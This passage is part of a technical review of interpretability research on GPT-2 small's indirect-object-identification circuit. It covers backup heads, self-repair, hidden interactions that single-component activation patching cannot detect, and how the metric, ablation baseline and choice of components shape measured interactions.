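Three of the four heads that most resemble Name Movers hardly change. Their negative INT suggests redundancy, but by this measure they are not redundant with the Name Movers, so some other part of the clean run, or a combination of parts, must reduce their effect. Head 10.2 has an INT of only −0.07, yet its NIE rises sixfold. Head 11.2, which normally favours the wrong name, changes most, although its INT is almost exactly zero. INT is therefore a poor predictor of which heads will compensate for the Name Movers.

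Gong and colleagues treat all eight heads as genuine backups. They rank every head by how much its ablation effect grows after the Name Movers are removed. A randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. To test whether the result is specific to the Name Movers, they remove other sets of three heads that do similar damage at similar depths. The figure then falls to about 40%, slightly worse than chance.

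The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Gong and colleagues measure the change in the whole output distribution, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure only the logit difference between the two names, Mary and John. A head could start to influence other words without changing that difference. The studies also ablate heads in different ways. As a group, the eight backup heads do compensate for some of the loss of the Name Movers. When Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

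### Harm that depends on other heads

The Negative Name Movers make the signs even harder to interpret. Without S-Inhibition head 8.6, the NIE of head 10.7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62, and that of head 11.10 from −0.83 to −0.41. All eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a Negative Name Mover have positive cross-interactions.

The Induction heads and the Negative Name Movers thus both have a positive INT, but their cross-interactions with the same S-Inhibition heads have opposite signs. Ablating head 8.6 roughly halves the effect of both Induction head 5.5 and Negative Name Mover 10.7. One of these effects is positive and changes by −0.50, while the other is negative and changes by +0.63. The opposite signs therefore don't mean that the two heads depend on the S-Inhibition heads in opposite ways. A positive cross-interaction can mean either that two heads duplicate each other or that one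 head's harm depends on the other. The two separate NIEs, reported alongside it, distinguish these cases.

Head 10.7 also depends on the Name Movers. Ablating all three raises its NIE from −1.25 to +0.27, a change of 1.52 logits, which is more than twice that of any backup head. The likely reason is *copy suppression*, which Callum McDougall and colleagues described in 2023. The head lowers the logit of whatever token the model is predicting, so it stops suppressing "Mary" when the model no longer favours "Mary". Much of what looks like backup behaviour in GPT-2 small may therefore be a reduction in copy suppression.

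### Overdetermination and preemption

The difficulty of finding backup heads has a precedent in philosophy. Most patching experiments use a counterfactual test of causation, in which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two standard problems with this test to neural networks, using an example of two children throwing rocks at a bottle.

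In *overdetermination*, Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle together, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if either rock were missing, so the counterfactual test implies that neither was a cause. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption, because the primary head's activity cancels the backup's effect until someone ablates the primary head.

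Mueller argues that ablating one head at a time would reveal the primary head but not the backup. This is true only if the backup compensates partially, as it usually does. If it compensated perfectly, ablating either head alone would have no effect. A two-by-two experiment would then give the same four scores as for two heads that normally do the same job, and telling the two cases apart would require looking at what the second head does in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that even this may not identify a backup, because a fully dormant one can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a head that never matters.

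Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Parallel components usually add to each other's effects, so each remains detectable. Chen and colleagues' OR gates are possible examples, but their edge-removal experiments don't show whether each input was already sufficient on its own in the normal run.

Mueller argues that models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so a search that misses a few redundant components to stay tractable would have systematic omissions. Mueller accepts that effects in networks are continuous, unlike the all-or-nothing rock example, but points out that researchers usually apply a threshold to decide which components belong in a circuit, which turns the effects back into a yes-or-no judgement. Mueller recommends testing components in both directions, by ablating them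 when they are active and activating them when they are not. This generalises noising and denoising, and it would find many redundant causes without a search over every combination.

### Self-repair after the Hydra effect

In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that later layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B compensated for the removal of earlier ones. They named this the *Hydra effect*, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite their study for the figure of about 70% compensation. The general term is now *self-repair*. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda published the most systematic study of it up to that point. They attributed self-repair partly to layer normalisation and partly to a few neurons in late MLP layers, and concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

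Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that compensate for an ablation were already opposing the ablated component in the intact model. In their account, ablation releases that opposition, so compensation doesn't require anything to switch on.

An ordinary ablation can't test this, because it has only two levels. A component that switches on after damage and one that responds in proportion to it can look identical at the two ends. Ahmad and colleagues therefore used intermediate levels. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. The team moved these core neurons in steps from their normal activation towards their activation on a matching statement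 with the opposite answer, and measured how much other directions in the model contributed at each step. Their proposed law is

contribution of r = own contribution + γ · λ

where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway and −1 after a complete swap. The slope γ is an interaction, since it gives the change in r's effect per unit of change in the core. A negative slope means that r contributes more as the core's signal weakens.

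Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two others with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the linear law, all with negative slopes. These results are good evidence against a sudden switch in these components, but weaker evidence for a single mechanism behind all self-repair, because the team selected the directions for their links to words about truth and falsity, and the main experiments cover one task. The linear law also does not hold outside the normal range of activations.

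Normalisation seems to explain less of the compensation than the 2024 study might suggest. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to it. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation scales in GPT-2 small, the backup heads' effects still grew about 80% as much as they did without freezing.

### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide self-repair into parts and compare them across model sizes. They ablate heads that retrieve the answer on IOI prompts, which are roughly the counterparts of the Name Movers. The *deficit* is the direct contribution that these heads lose, and the *harm* is the fall in the logit difference that remains after the rest of the model has responded:

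harm = deficit − release of suppression − backup response − change in normalisation

The backup response includes the changes in all the other heads and MLP layers. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 was released suppression and 0.51 was the backup response. Some of the backup response could come from the kind of components Ahmad and colleagues describe, so the two accounts are compatible.

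The next experiment used six Pythia models trained on the same data. Gupta and colleagues chose ablations with similar deficits, then repeated them while holding the responding heads at their normal outputs. In the table, repair is the deficit minus the harm, so the logit difference rose wherever the repair exceeded the deficit. The last two columns show how much the harm grew when the responding heads were held fixed.

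| Pythia model | Deficit | Repair | Extra harm, backups held | Extra harm, backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 1B | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 1.29 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage, while the three larger ones repaired about a third to a half, partly because they have less suppression to release. Suppressor heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and only 0.2 in the 12B model.

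Heads in larger models still interact, even though their net repair is smaller. In the 12B model, the heads' net backup response was only 0.07 logits, but preventing selected heads from responding increased the harm by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful responses partly cancel, but they have not tested this. The responses are also spread across more heads. One head supplied at least 90% of the positive response in the 1B model, while it took 34 heads to reach that share in the 12B model.

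Six models from one family are a small sample for a claim about scale, and each was trained only once. A second family, OPT, showed a similar overall trend when the team reduced the numerical precision of the retrieval heads' weights instead of ablating them. All these experiments used open models with at most 12 billion parameters, so they don't show how much self-repair occurs in the far larger models now in use.

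## Interactions that patching one component at a time cannot detect

Experiments that patched two or more heads together revealed the cross-interactions in the IOI circuit. Most patching studies change one component at a time, and their results can fit a model without interactions and a model with large interactions equally well. Adding more prompts won't distinguish the two models if their predictions differ only for untested combinations of patches.

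Statisticians call this problem *confounding* or *aliasing*. NIST's handbook page *Confounding (also called aliasing)* describes it as losing the ability to estimate some effects or interactions. In *The algebraic method in experimental design*, Maruri-Aguilar and Wynn (2012) treat a design as a list of points, each giving the value of every factor in one run. They define two polynomials as aliased if they have the same value at every point. In one of their examples, a six-run design with three factors, the first two factors always take the same value, so any effect of the first could equally be due to the second.

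Single knockouts have the same weakness. They cannot distinguish the model with two redundant heads, which scores 3 when intact and after either single knockout, from a model that always scores 3 because neither head does anything.

Aliasing is one reason a mechanistic explanation may not be unique. In tests on small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that perfectly reproduced a network's behaviour and several algorithms that perfectly matched its internal computation.

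### A hidden term for two heads

In an ordinary experiment, the experimenter sets every factor, but in activation patching, the experimenter sets the output of head A and the network determines what a later head B computes in response. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) therefore starts with the question of which internal states an experiment reaches.

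They summarise the outputs of A and B as two numbers, a and b, with clean values a0 and b0. Suppose B follows A by the rule b = ma + c. Patching A moves the model along this line, and patching B changes b while a stays at a0. Now consider the term

g = (a − a0)(b − ma − c)

The first factor is zero whenever A is clean, and the second is zero whenever B has the value it computes from A. At least one of these conditions holds in every single-patch run, so g is zero in all of them.

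For example, suppose b = 2a + 1 and a0 = 1, so b0 = 3. The table compares two hypotheses, that the score is a + b and that it is a + b + g.

| Intervention | a | b | g | a + b | a + b + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch A, B recomputes | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Patch B | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Patch A, hold B clean | 3 | 3 | −8 | 6 | −2 |
| Patch both | 3 | 10 | 6 | 13 | 19 |

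The hypotheses agree in the first three rows and would agree for any other single patch. They differ greatly in the last two.

Expanding g shows why it stays hidden:

g = (a − a0)(b − b0) − m(a − a0)²

The first part is the ordinary interaction of A and B, and the second is a nonlinearity in A's own effect. When a researcher patches only A, b − b0 equals m(a − a0), so the two parts cancel. If the score changes nonlinearly with A, the nonlinearity could come from A alone or from A's interaction with B, and researchers can't tell which by patching one component at a time.

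Holding B at its clean value while patching A, which Kadu and colleagues call *clamping*, reveals g. But clamping alone can't detect the ordinary interaction (a − a0)(b − b0), because one of its factors is always zero. If m is not zero, each design misses a term the other can detect. Using both designs still leaves a hidden term of degree 3, (a − a0)(b − ma − c)(b − b0).

### How much can stay hidden

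Once researchers know which states an experiment reaches, they can work out, without knowing the scores, which hypotheses it can separate. They have to specify the hypotheses, because two functions that agree at a finite number of states can differ in any way elsewhere. Kadu and colleagues call the set of differences that an experiment can't detect its *blind space*.

They calculated its size for cubic polynomials, assuming that every component responds linearly to those before it. Along one straight line, a cubic has four coefficients that an experiment can estimate. All the single-patch lines meet at the clean state, so each line after the first adds only three more.

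| Components | Coefficients in a cubic | Constraints from single patches | Undetectable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

With two components, the three missing dimensions are g, ag and bg. Patching the components jointly, using every combination of four values for each, would determine all the coefficients. This takes 16 runs for two components and 1,024 for five. The percentages measure the share of dimensions in the cubic class, not the probability that a real network contains a hidden interaction.

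Curved connections hide less. A hidden polynomial must be zero along the whole curve that B follows when A changes, and a more complicated curve requires a polynomial of higher degree. A linear connection can hide a term of degree 2. For a layer-normalisation or RMSNorm connection, the curve has the form

b = β + ωa / √(κa² + ε)

Squaring to remove the root gives a polynomial equation of degree 4. The factor (a − a0) raises the degree of the simplest hidden term to 5, which is outside the cubic class. Softmax involves exponentials, and Kadu and colleagues prove that no nonzero polynomial is zero everywhere along the softmax curve they analyse. The same is true of a sigmoid-gated connection.

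These proofs assume that A can take a continuous range of values. In a finite experiment, some polynomial of high enough degree is zero at every tested state. A term can also be nearly zero along a softmax curve, which would make it hard to detect in practice.

### Weak evidence in trained models

Kadu and colleagues then examined 185 experiments on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, covering five tasks. Each experiment patched two attention layers with outputs from other prompts, using 448 runs that patched one layer and 256 that patched both. They reduced each layer's output to one number, its component along the direction that separates the logits of the two answers.

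Single patching had at least some sensitivity to every cubic hypothesis in these experiments, because the second layer's output scattered around the fitted line, which made g small but not zero. The team estimated a0, m and c from half of the recorded states, without using any scores, and calculated the mean square of g on the other half. In 171 of the 185 experiments, the mean square was more than ten times larger under joint patching than under single patching, which corresponds to a root mean square more than about three times larger.

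Random cubic terms sometimes came close to the same ratio, so the team also compared g with 200 of them in each experiment. In 180 experiments, the ratio for g exceeded those of 95% of the random terms. The ratio for the textbook interaction, (a − a0)(b − b0), exceeded the tenfold threshold in 144. It did nearly as well as g because many of the connections were almost flat, which makes the two terms nearly the same. Among the 107 experiments with stronger connections, the median ratio was 38.7 for g and 13.2 for the textbook term.

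The 185 experiments are not independent. They fall into 38 groups that each share a model, task and prompt, and g passed the tenfold mark in every experiment in only 28 of those groups. The team had also inspected the data before choosing this analysis. More importantly, the ratios measure how visible an interaction would be if it existed, so a poorly tested interaction may still be zero.

Poor evidence about how components combine does not necessarily change which components are identified. Kadu and colleagues registered a prediction that a circuit found with either of two types of intervention would lose much of its faithfulness when tested with the other. The prediction failed, and the two types of intervention recovered largely the same components.

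### The four-point transport contrast

Suppose a researcher has measured the effect of replacing head B's output with v, and wants to know whether this effect would be the same if an earlier head A had output u. The researcher can test this directly by performing the missing runs. Let Y(u, v) be the score when A's output is set to u and B's is set to v, with 0 standing for a clean output.

| | B held clean | B forced to v |
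|---|---|---|
| A clean | Y(0, 0), the clean run | Y(0, v), patching B alone |
| A forced to u | Y(u, 0), extra run | Y(u, v), extra run |

Patching A alone doesn't supply either of the extra runs, because B then recomputes to some other value. Kadu and colleagues define the *transport contrast* as

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

This is the two-by-two interaction I, with forced outputs as the levels. If T is zero, B has exactly the same effect when A is changed. In the numerical example, with a forced to 3 and b to 10, T is 13 − 6 − 11 + 4 = 0 under the first hypothesis and 19 + 2 − 11 + 4 = 14 under the second. Unlike the earlier analysis, this test doesn't require summarising a head's output as a single number.

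### From S-Inhibition heads to Name Movers

Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover as B. They paired each of four S-Inhibition heads with each of three Name Movers and tested the twelve pairs on three prompts, which gave 36 cases. They excluded five cases in which joint patching hardly changed the score or the run failed, leaving 31. Each case included 256 combinations of u and v.

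In the median case, the root mean square of T was 0.00709 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. So on average, the Name Mover's effect hardly depended on the S-Inhibition head's output. But individual combinations could deviate more. The largest deviation within each case had a median of 17.4% of the typical effect, and the largest across all cases was about 0.30 logits.

The team then preregistered a replication on 24 new prompts, three from each of eight IOI templates they had not used before. In at least seven templates, the median root mean square of T had to be below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the range of scores produced by patching the Name Mover. All eight templates met both criteria, with medians from 0.007 to 0.018 logits and from 0.52% to 0.88% of the range.

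The first criterion was easy to meet, since 0.10 logits is 14 times the original median. The second criterion is also less strict than it seems, because the range included patches that went beyond a full replacement. In the original cases, the range was typically 6.5 times the Name Mover's typical effect, so 1% of the range would be about 6.5% of that effect.

The comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The controls were four early heads with no known role in IOI, paired with the same Name Movers. The median contrast was only 0.0002 logits for these pairs, compared with 0.012 for the circuit's pairs. But the replication's rules required at least 90% of the cases in each group to have contrasts more than ten times the numerical noise. All 281 circuit cases met this threshold, but only 111 of the 268 control cases did. The design also confounds a head's role with its depth, because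 the controls are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8. Since the registered plan required every criterion to pass, Kadu and colleagues still describe the transport result as exploratory.

### Additive here, interacting elsewhere

Near-additivity on this connection is consistent with the large interactions found elsewhere in the circuit, because the test fixes the Name Mover's output and so removes the main route by which S-Inhibition heads influence it. Wang and colleagues had isolated that route by patching only the paths from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers' queries. The Name Movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". When the Name Mover's output is fixed, a change in its attention cannot affect that output.

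The cross-interaction xINT, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure, leaves this route open, because B recomputes when they patch only A. If both experiments use the same replacement outputs, the two quantities are related by

xINT = −T − (loss from A that passes through B)

where the loss through B is Y(u, 0) minus the score after patching A alone. Take the simplest possible chain, in which B copies A's output and the score is B's output. If the clean output is 1 and both replacements are 0, T is 0 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 0. Patching A, B or both costs 1 point in each case, so xINT is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The chain has a large cross-interaction even though every step in it is linear.

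The small values of T therefore suggest that the rest of the model combines the two forced outputs almost additively in the tested states. They don't show whether the S-Inhibition heads change what the Name Movers write. They also don't conflict with the mediated interaction of −2.28 for Name Mover 9.9, because that measurement compares two prompts, which changes many heads' outputs at once.

### A failed attempt to predict the missing runs

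Fitting a model might take less compute than the extra runs, and Kadu and colleagues tried this on the 31 IOI cases. They described the S-Inhibition head's output by its component along the direction that most strongly affects the Name Mover's query, and the Name Mover's output by its direct effect on the logit difference. They then fitted a cubic polynomial in these two numbers to the single-patch runs and used it to predict T.

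The median error was 7.45 logits, compared with an error of 0.010 from predicting that T is always zero. When the team refitted the model without interaction terms, its R² for predicting the scores of joint runs rose from −439 to 0.70.

Single patches provide little information about the interaction terms, because the Name Mover's coordinate varied only 7% as much when the team patched the S-Inhibition head as when they patched the Name Mover directly. Small errors in that narrow range can become very large when the model extrapolates to joint patches. The cubic form also fit poorly, since even when fitted to joint runs, the model had an error of 0.043 logits, still worse than predicting zero.

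The same fit would have supported the false conclusion that the interaction was specific to the circuit. With a standard estimate of the error variance, it rejected additivity in 26 of the 31 circuit cases and none of the 28 control cases. Under five alternative estimates, however, it also rejected additivity in 8 to 16 of the control cases. The model's nominal 95% confidence regions were unreliable too. The limits they implied for the size of T held at all 256 combinations in only 12 of the 31 circuit cases.

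### What to record and report

Kadu and colleagues recommend recording the internal states that each intervention produces, as well as the scores, so that researchers can check which hypotheses their experiment separates. Researchers should choose the class of hypotheses and how to summarise each component before using the scores to adjust either. They should also check that a working model predicts joint runs it was not fitted to before they trust its confidence intervals.

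Comparisons between designs need to use the same range of intervention strengths. The team's single patches ranged from half a step in the opposite direction to one and a half times a full replacement, while their first joint patches used only full replacements. With these mismatched ranges, joint patching appeared to provide unusually weak evidence about some polynomial in 105 of the 185 experiments. When both designs used the same range, the number fell to 9. Researchers who choose a summary direction from the data should also test it on prompts and replacement outputs other than those used to choose it.

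To claim that a head's effect carries over, researchers should state in advance which outputs they will test, how they will average the results and how small the contrast must be to support the claim. They should measure numerical noise by repeating the runs with a different batch size, and report a comparison as unresolved if either group's result is too close to that noise. The contrast takes at most two extra runs for each combination of outputs.

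## How interactions depend on the metric, the baseline and the choice of parts

An interaction between two components is measured on a chosen scale by moving both components between chosen values. Changing the scale, the replacement values or the components can shrink the interaction, remove it or reverse its sign. An interaction can still be evidence about the model, because some interactions survive every reasonable change of scale, and changing the replacement values or components often changes what the experiment measures.

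### One experiment on three scales

Suppose the logit difference is −4 when two components are ablated, and restoring each one adds 2. If the model chooses between only two answers, the logit difference determines the probability of the right one.

| Scale | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.28 |
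| Log probability | −4.018 | −2.127 | −2.127 | −0.693 | −0.46 |

The same four runs can show no interaction, a positive one or a negative one, depending on the metric. The interaction in probability also depends on the starting logit difference. It is −0.28 if the logit difference starts at 0 instead of −4, and zero if it starts at −2.

Accuracy distorts the result even more, because it counts only whether the right answer has the higher logit. Suppose two components each add 2 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, whatever its starting value. If the difference starts at −3, the model needs both components to get the answer right, which looks like an AND. If it starts at −1, either component is enough, which looks like an OR.

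### Which interactions a change of scale can remove

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) illustrates this problem with a memory experiment in which recall falls further over time in one condition than in another. Recall probability is only an indirect measure of the information stored in memory, so the larger drop does not necessarily mean that people forget faster in that condition. Loftus drew four possible increasing curves relating recall probability to stored information. Under two of them, forgetting was faster in that condition, under one it was equally fast in both, and under one it was slower.

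An interaction is *removable* if some increasing transformation of the score makes the effects additive. In a *crossover* interaction, the effect of one factor changes sign with the level of the other, and no increasing transformation can remove it. Suppose A raises the score when B is intact and lowers it when B is ablated. An increasing transformation preserves the order of the scores, so A's effect stays positive in one case and negative in the other, and the two effects can't be made equal.

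If A and B each raise the score whatever the state of the other, some order-preserving transformation of the score always removes the interaction. In this case, Y00 is the lowest score and Y11 the highest. One such transformation maps Y00 to 0, Y10 to p, Y01 to q and Y11 to p + q, where p and q are positive and in the same order as Y10 and Y01.

The sizes of the effects determine which case applies. A component's two simple effects are its main effect plus and minus half of I, so the interaction is a crossover if half of I is larger than at least one of the main effects. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, give the general rule that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two experiment is always uninterpretable without knowledge of the scale. The rule also covers main effects, because when a small main effect is the average of a gain and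 a loss, transforming the scale can change its sign.

XOR is a crossover interaction. Perfect AND and OR rules are on the boundary between crossover and removable interactions, because each component has exactly no effect when the other is in one of its two states. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call such cases "borderline nonremovable" and warn that an effect may seem to be zero only because performance is at its floor or ceiling. They classified 66 significant interactions from one year of a psychology journal and found only four clear crossovers.

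In Gong and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 small, the Name Movers and the backup heads each help whether or not the other group is intact, so a change of scale can remove their interaction. Raising the odds of "Mary" over "John" to the power of about 2.2 makes the four average scores additive, but that quantity is hard to interpret. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, advise against removing an interaction by moving to such a scale. They also warn that accepting only crossovers as real would mean overlooking important interactions.

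The interaction between the IOI circuit and the other 118 heads is a crossover. The other heads raise the average logit difference when the circuit is intact and lower it when the circuit is ablated, so no increasing transformation of the averages can make the effects additive. Transforming each prompt's score before averaging could give a different result, because the average of the transformed scores generally differs from the transform of the average score. However, the other heads also lowered the score in most individual prompt pairs when the circuit was ablated.

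### Additive and multiplicative effects in medicine

Epidemiologists often have to choose between adding risks and multiplying them. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives lung cancer risks of 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.67% for asbestos alone, 0.95% for smoking alone and 4.50% for both. The joint risk is 2.99 percentage points higher than additive effects would predict, but only 0.78 times what multiplicative effects would predict. Two exposures that both affect a risk must interact on at least one of these scales, so knowing only that they interact on some scale is not very informative.

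The purpose of a study can determine which scale to use. In a variation on another of VanderWeele and Knol's examples, a drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is larger in the first group, but 100 doses would cure three extra people there and five in the second, so a doctor with a limited supply needs the additive scale. Someone who wants to know how often a model will give a harmful answer needs probabilities, even if its computation is simpler to describe in logits.

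### Tukey's test for a curved scale

The statistician John Tukey published a test in 1949 that can detect interactions of the kind a curved scale produces. Franck and Osborne (2016), in *Exploring Interaction Effects in Two-Factor Studies using the hiddenf Package in R*, give its model as

y = μ + τi + βj + ν · τi · βj + error

where τi and βj are the effects of level i of one factor and level j of the other. If the score is a gently curved function of an additive quantity, its main interaction is proportional to the product τi · βj. The test fits the additive model, adds the squares of the fitted values as an extra term and checks whether that term improves the fit. It needs only one observation per cell, but at least one factor must have three or more levels.

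Wang and colleagues' experiment on the position and identity signals had three levels of one factor and two of the other. Tukey's test on the six average logit differences gives ν ≈ −0.04 and an F statistic of about 1. This is no evidence of curvature, but with only six cells the test could easily miss it.

Tukey's test can also miss interactions of other shapes. Franck and Osborne analysed the proportion of samples containing a strain of bacteria at four turkey-processing plants over five years. The proportion peaked in the third year at two plants and in the fourth year at the other two. Tukey's test did not detect an interaction (p = 0.71), but a test that allowed the plants to fall into two groups did (p = 0.03).

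### Logit difference, probability or KL divergence

Researchers know exactly how a language model converts logits into probabilities, so they can calculate how much of an interaction in probability arises at that last step. Psychologists usually can't do the same, because they don't know how a measured score relates to the process behind it.

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the natural unit because components act by adding to the residual stream. A component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name gets a score of 1 in logit difference whatever the other components do. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge exceptions, such as components whose output depends on the current logit difference. The copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small seem to be an example, so their interactions don't come from the choice of units.

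*KL divergence* measures how far the ablated model's output distribution has moved from the original. It detects changes that a comparison of two names would miss, and it counts harmful and helpful changes alike. This can create a crossover even when the effects on the logits are additive. Suppose the intact logit difference is 0, ablating A raises it by 2 and ablating B lowers it by 2. With only two possible answers, each ablation alone gives a KL divergence of 0.43, but both together give 0. Ablating B therefore increases the divergence when A is intact and decreases it when A is ablated. The proof about crossovers doesn't apply because KL divergence isn't an increasing function of logit difference.

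Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared logit difference with probability in an early study of patching methods in 2023. More recent work often reports several measures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, reports KL divergence, accuracy and the average probability of the correct token. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several, since this takes little computation compared with running the model.

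Even with a fixed metric, the choice of threshold can reverse a comparison. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared IOI circuits in a standard model and an adversarially trained one. The standard model needed fewer connections to reach 70% faithfulness, but at 90% it needed 4,000 and the adversarially trained model needed 1,000. The paper doesn't count anything below 85% faithfulness as a circuit, so the reversal depends on a comparison at 70% that this cutoff would exclude.

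### What counts as "removed"

Ablation requires a replacement value, and different values define different levels of the factor. Suppose the score is the product of two components' outputs, a × b, and both outputs are 3 in the intact model. With replacement values a0 and b0, the interaction is

I = (3 − a0)(3 − b0)

Replacing both outputs with zero gives I = 9. Replacing them with averages of 2 and 2 gives I = 1, and averages of 4 and 2 give I = −1. All three results are correct for the same function, because each describes a different pair of changes. For the same reason, the choice of corrupted prompt affects INT.

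*Resample ablation* takes the replacement from another prompt, often one chosen at random. In this example, drawing a0 and b0 from separate prompts gives the same average interaction as mean ablation, while drawing both from the same prompt adds their covariance. A researcher who ablates two heads together therefore needs to report whether both replacements came from the same prompt.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm performance. It can cause *deletion*, the removal of information the model needs, or *spoofing*, the insertion of misleading information that makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or enter a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original predictions. No other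 replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average, because the average loss over several constants can't be lower than the loss from the best one.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of its loss under mean ablation and 17.7% of its loss under resample ablation. Spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later components misleading input, may therefore cause much of the apparent damage from the usual methods. An interaction measured with zero ablation could then be between two misleading inputs rather than between the two components' normal contributions.

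If a researcher using optimal ablation in a factorial experiment finds the best constant for A alone and then finds new constants for ablating A and B together, A's ablated level differs between the two cells, so the four scores no longer measure an interaction between two fixed changes. Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem by computing one constant for each component in advance, though constants chosen separately may not be the best pair.

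### How much the choice of ablation matters

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices in the design of an ablation experiment, including the replacement value, the token positions and whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them. Each of the seven earlier studies it reviews made a different combination of choices.

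They then retested the IOI circuit, which had originally kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components. Ablating connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores, and ablating every token position gave lower ones. Scores rose when they calculated a percentage for each prompt before averaging, instead of averaging the logit differences first.

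When they ablated connections only at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well above 100%. A score above 100% means that ablating everything outside the circuit raises the logit difference. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, ablating the other heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44. The two studies ablated different parts of the model, but the comparison suggests that even the crossover between the circuit and the rest may depend on the type of ablation.

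Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. In one small compiled transformer, a connection carries only positional information, which is the same for every prompt. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which preserves it. Three search methods had appeared to fail on this model because they used resampling while the "correct" circuit assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling as well, all three methods found it.

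Later results are mixed on whether the baseline matters. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits found by patching from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, two of its circuits for completing Python documentation had an accuracy of 0.00, while another still had 0.92. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), by contrast, the baseline made no difference to accuracy. The model had learned from examples to add 1 to every sum, and ablating the relevant heads returned it to ordinary addition with 100% accuracy under zero ablation, mean ablation and replacements matched to each prompt. But accuracy can be the same 0% or 100% under different baselines even when the logits differ greatly.

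Researchers also disagree about which method is best. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) prefers mean ablation, partly because it finds more complete circuits than activation patching. The paper acknowledges that mean ablation is a weaker test than replacing an irrelevant component with any value it normally takes. That stronger test was much harder for the paper's circuits to pass.

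### Different coordinates, different interactions

The product xy is a pure interaction between x and y. Now let u = x + y and v = x − y. Then

xy = u²/4 − v²/4

which is additive in u and v. The function hasn't changed, only the variables used to describe it. Berrington de González and Cox make a similar point about experiments in which the factors are coordinates in a space. Near any point, a smooth function is approximately quadratic, and rotating the axes can remove all its two-way interactions there. They see no general reason to expect the original axes to be the right ones.

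Attention heads may interact because they are the wrong units of analysis. A head may carry several signals, and one signal may be spread over several heads. Wang and colleagues' experiment supports this, because the position and identity signals had nearly additive effects even though the heads in the circuit interact strongly.

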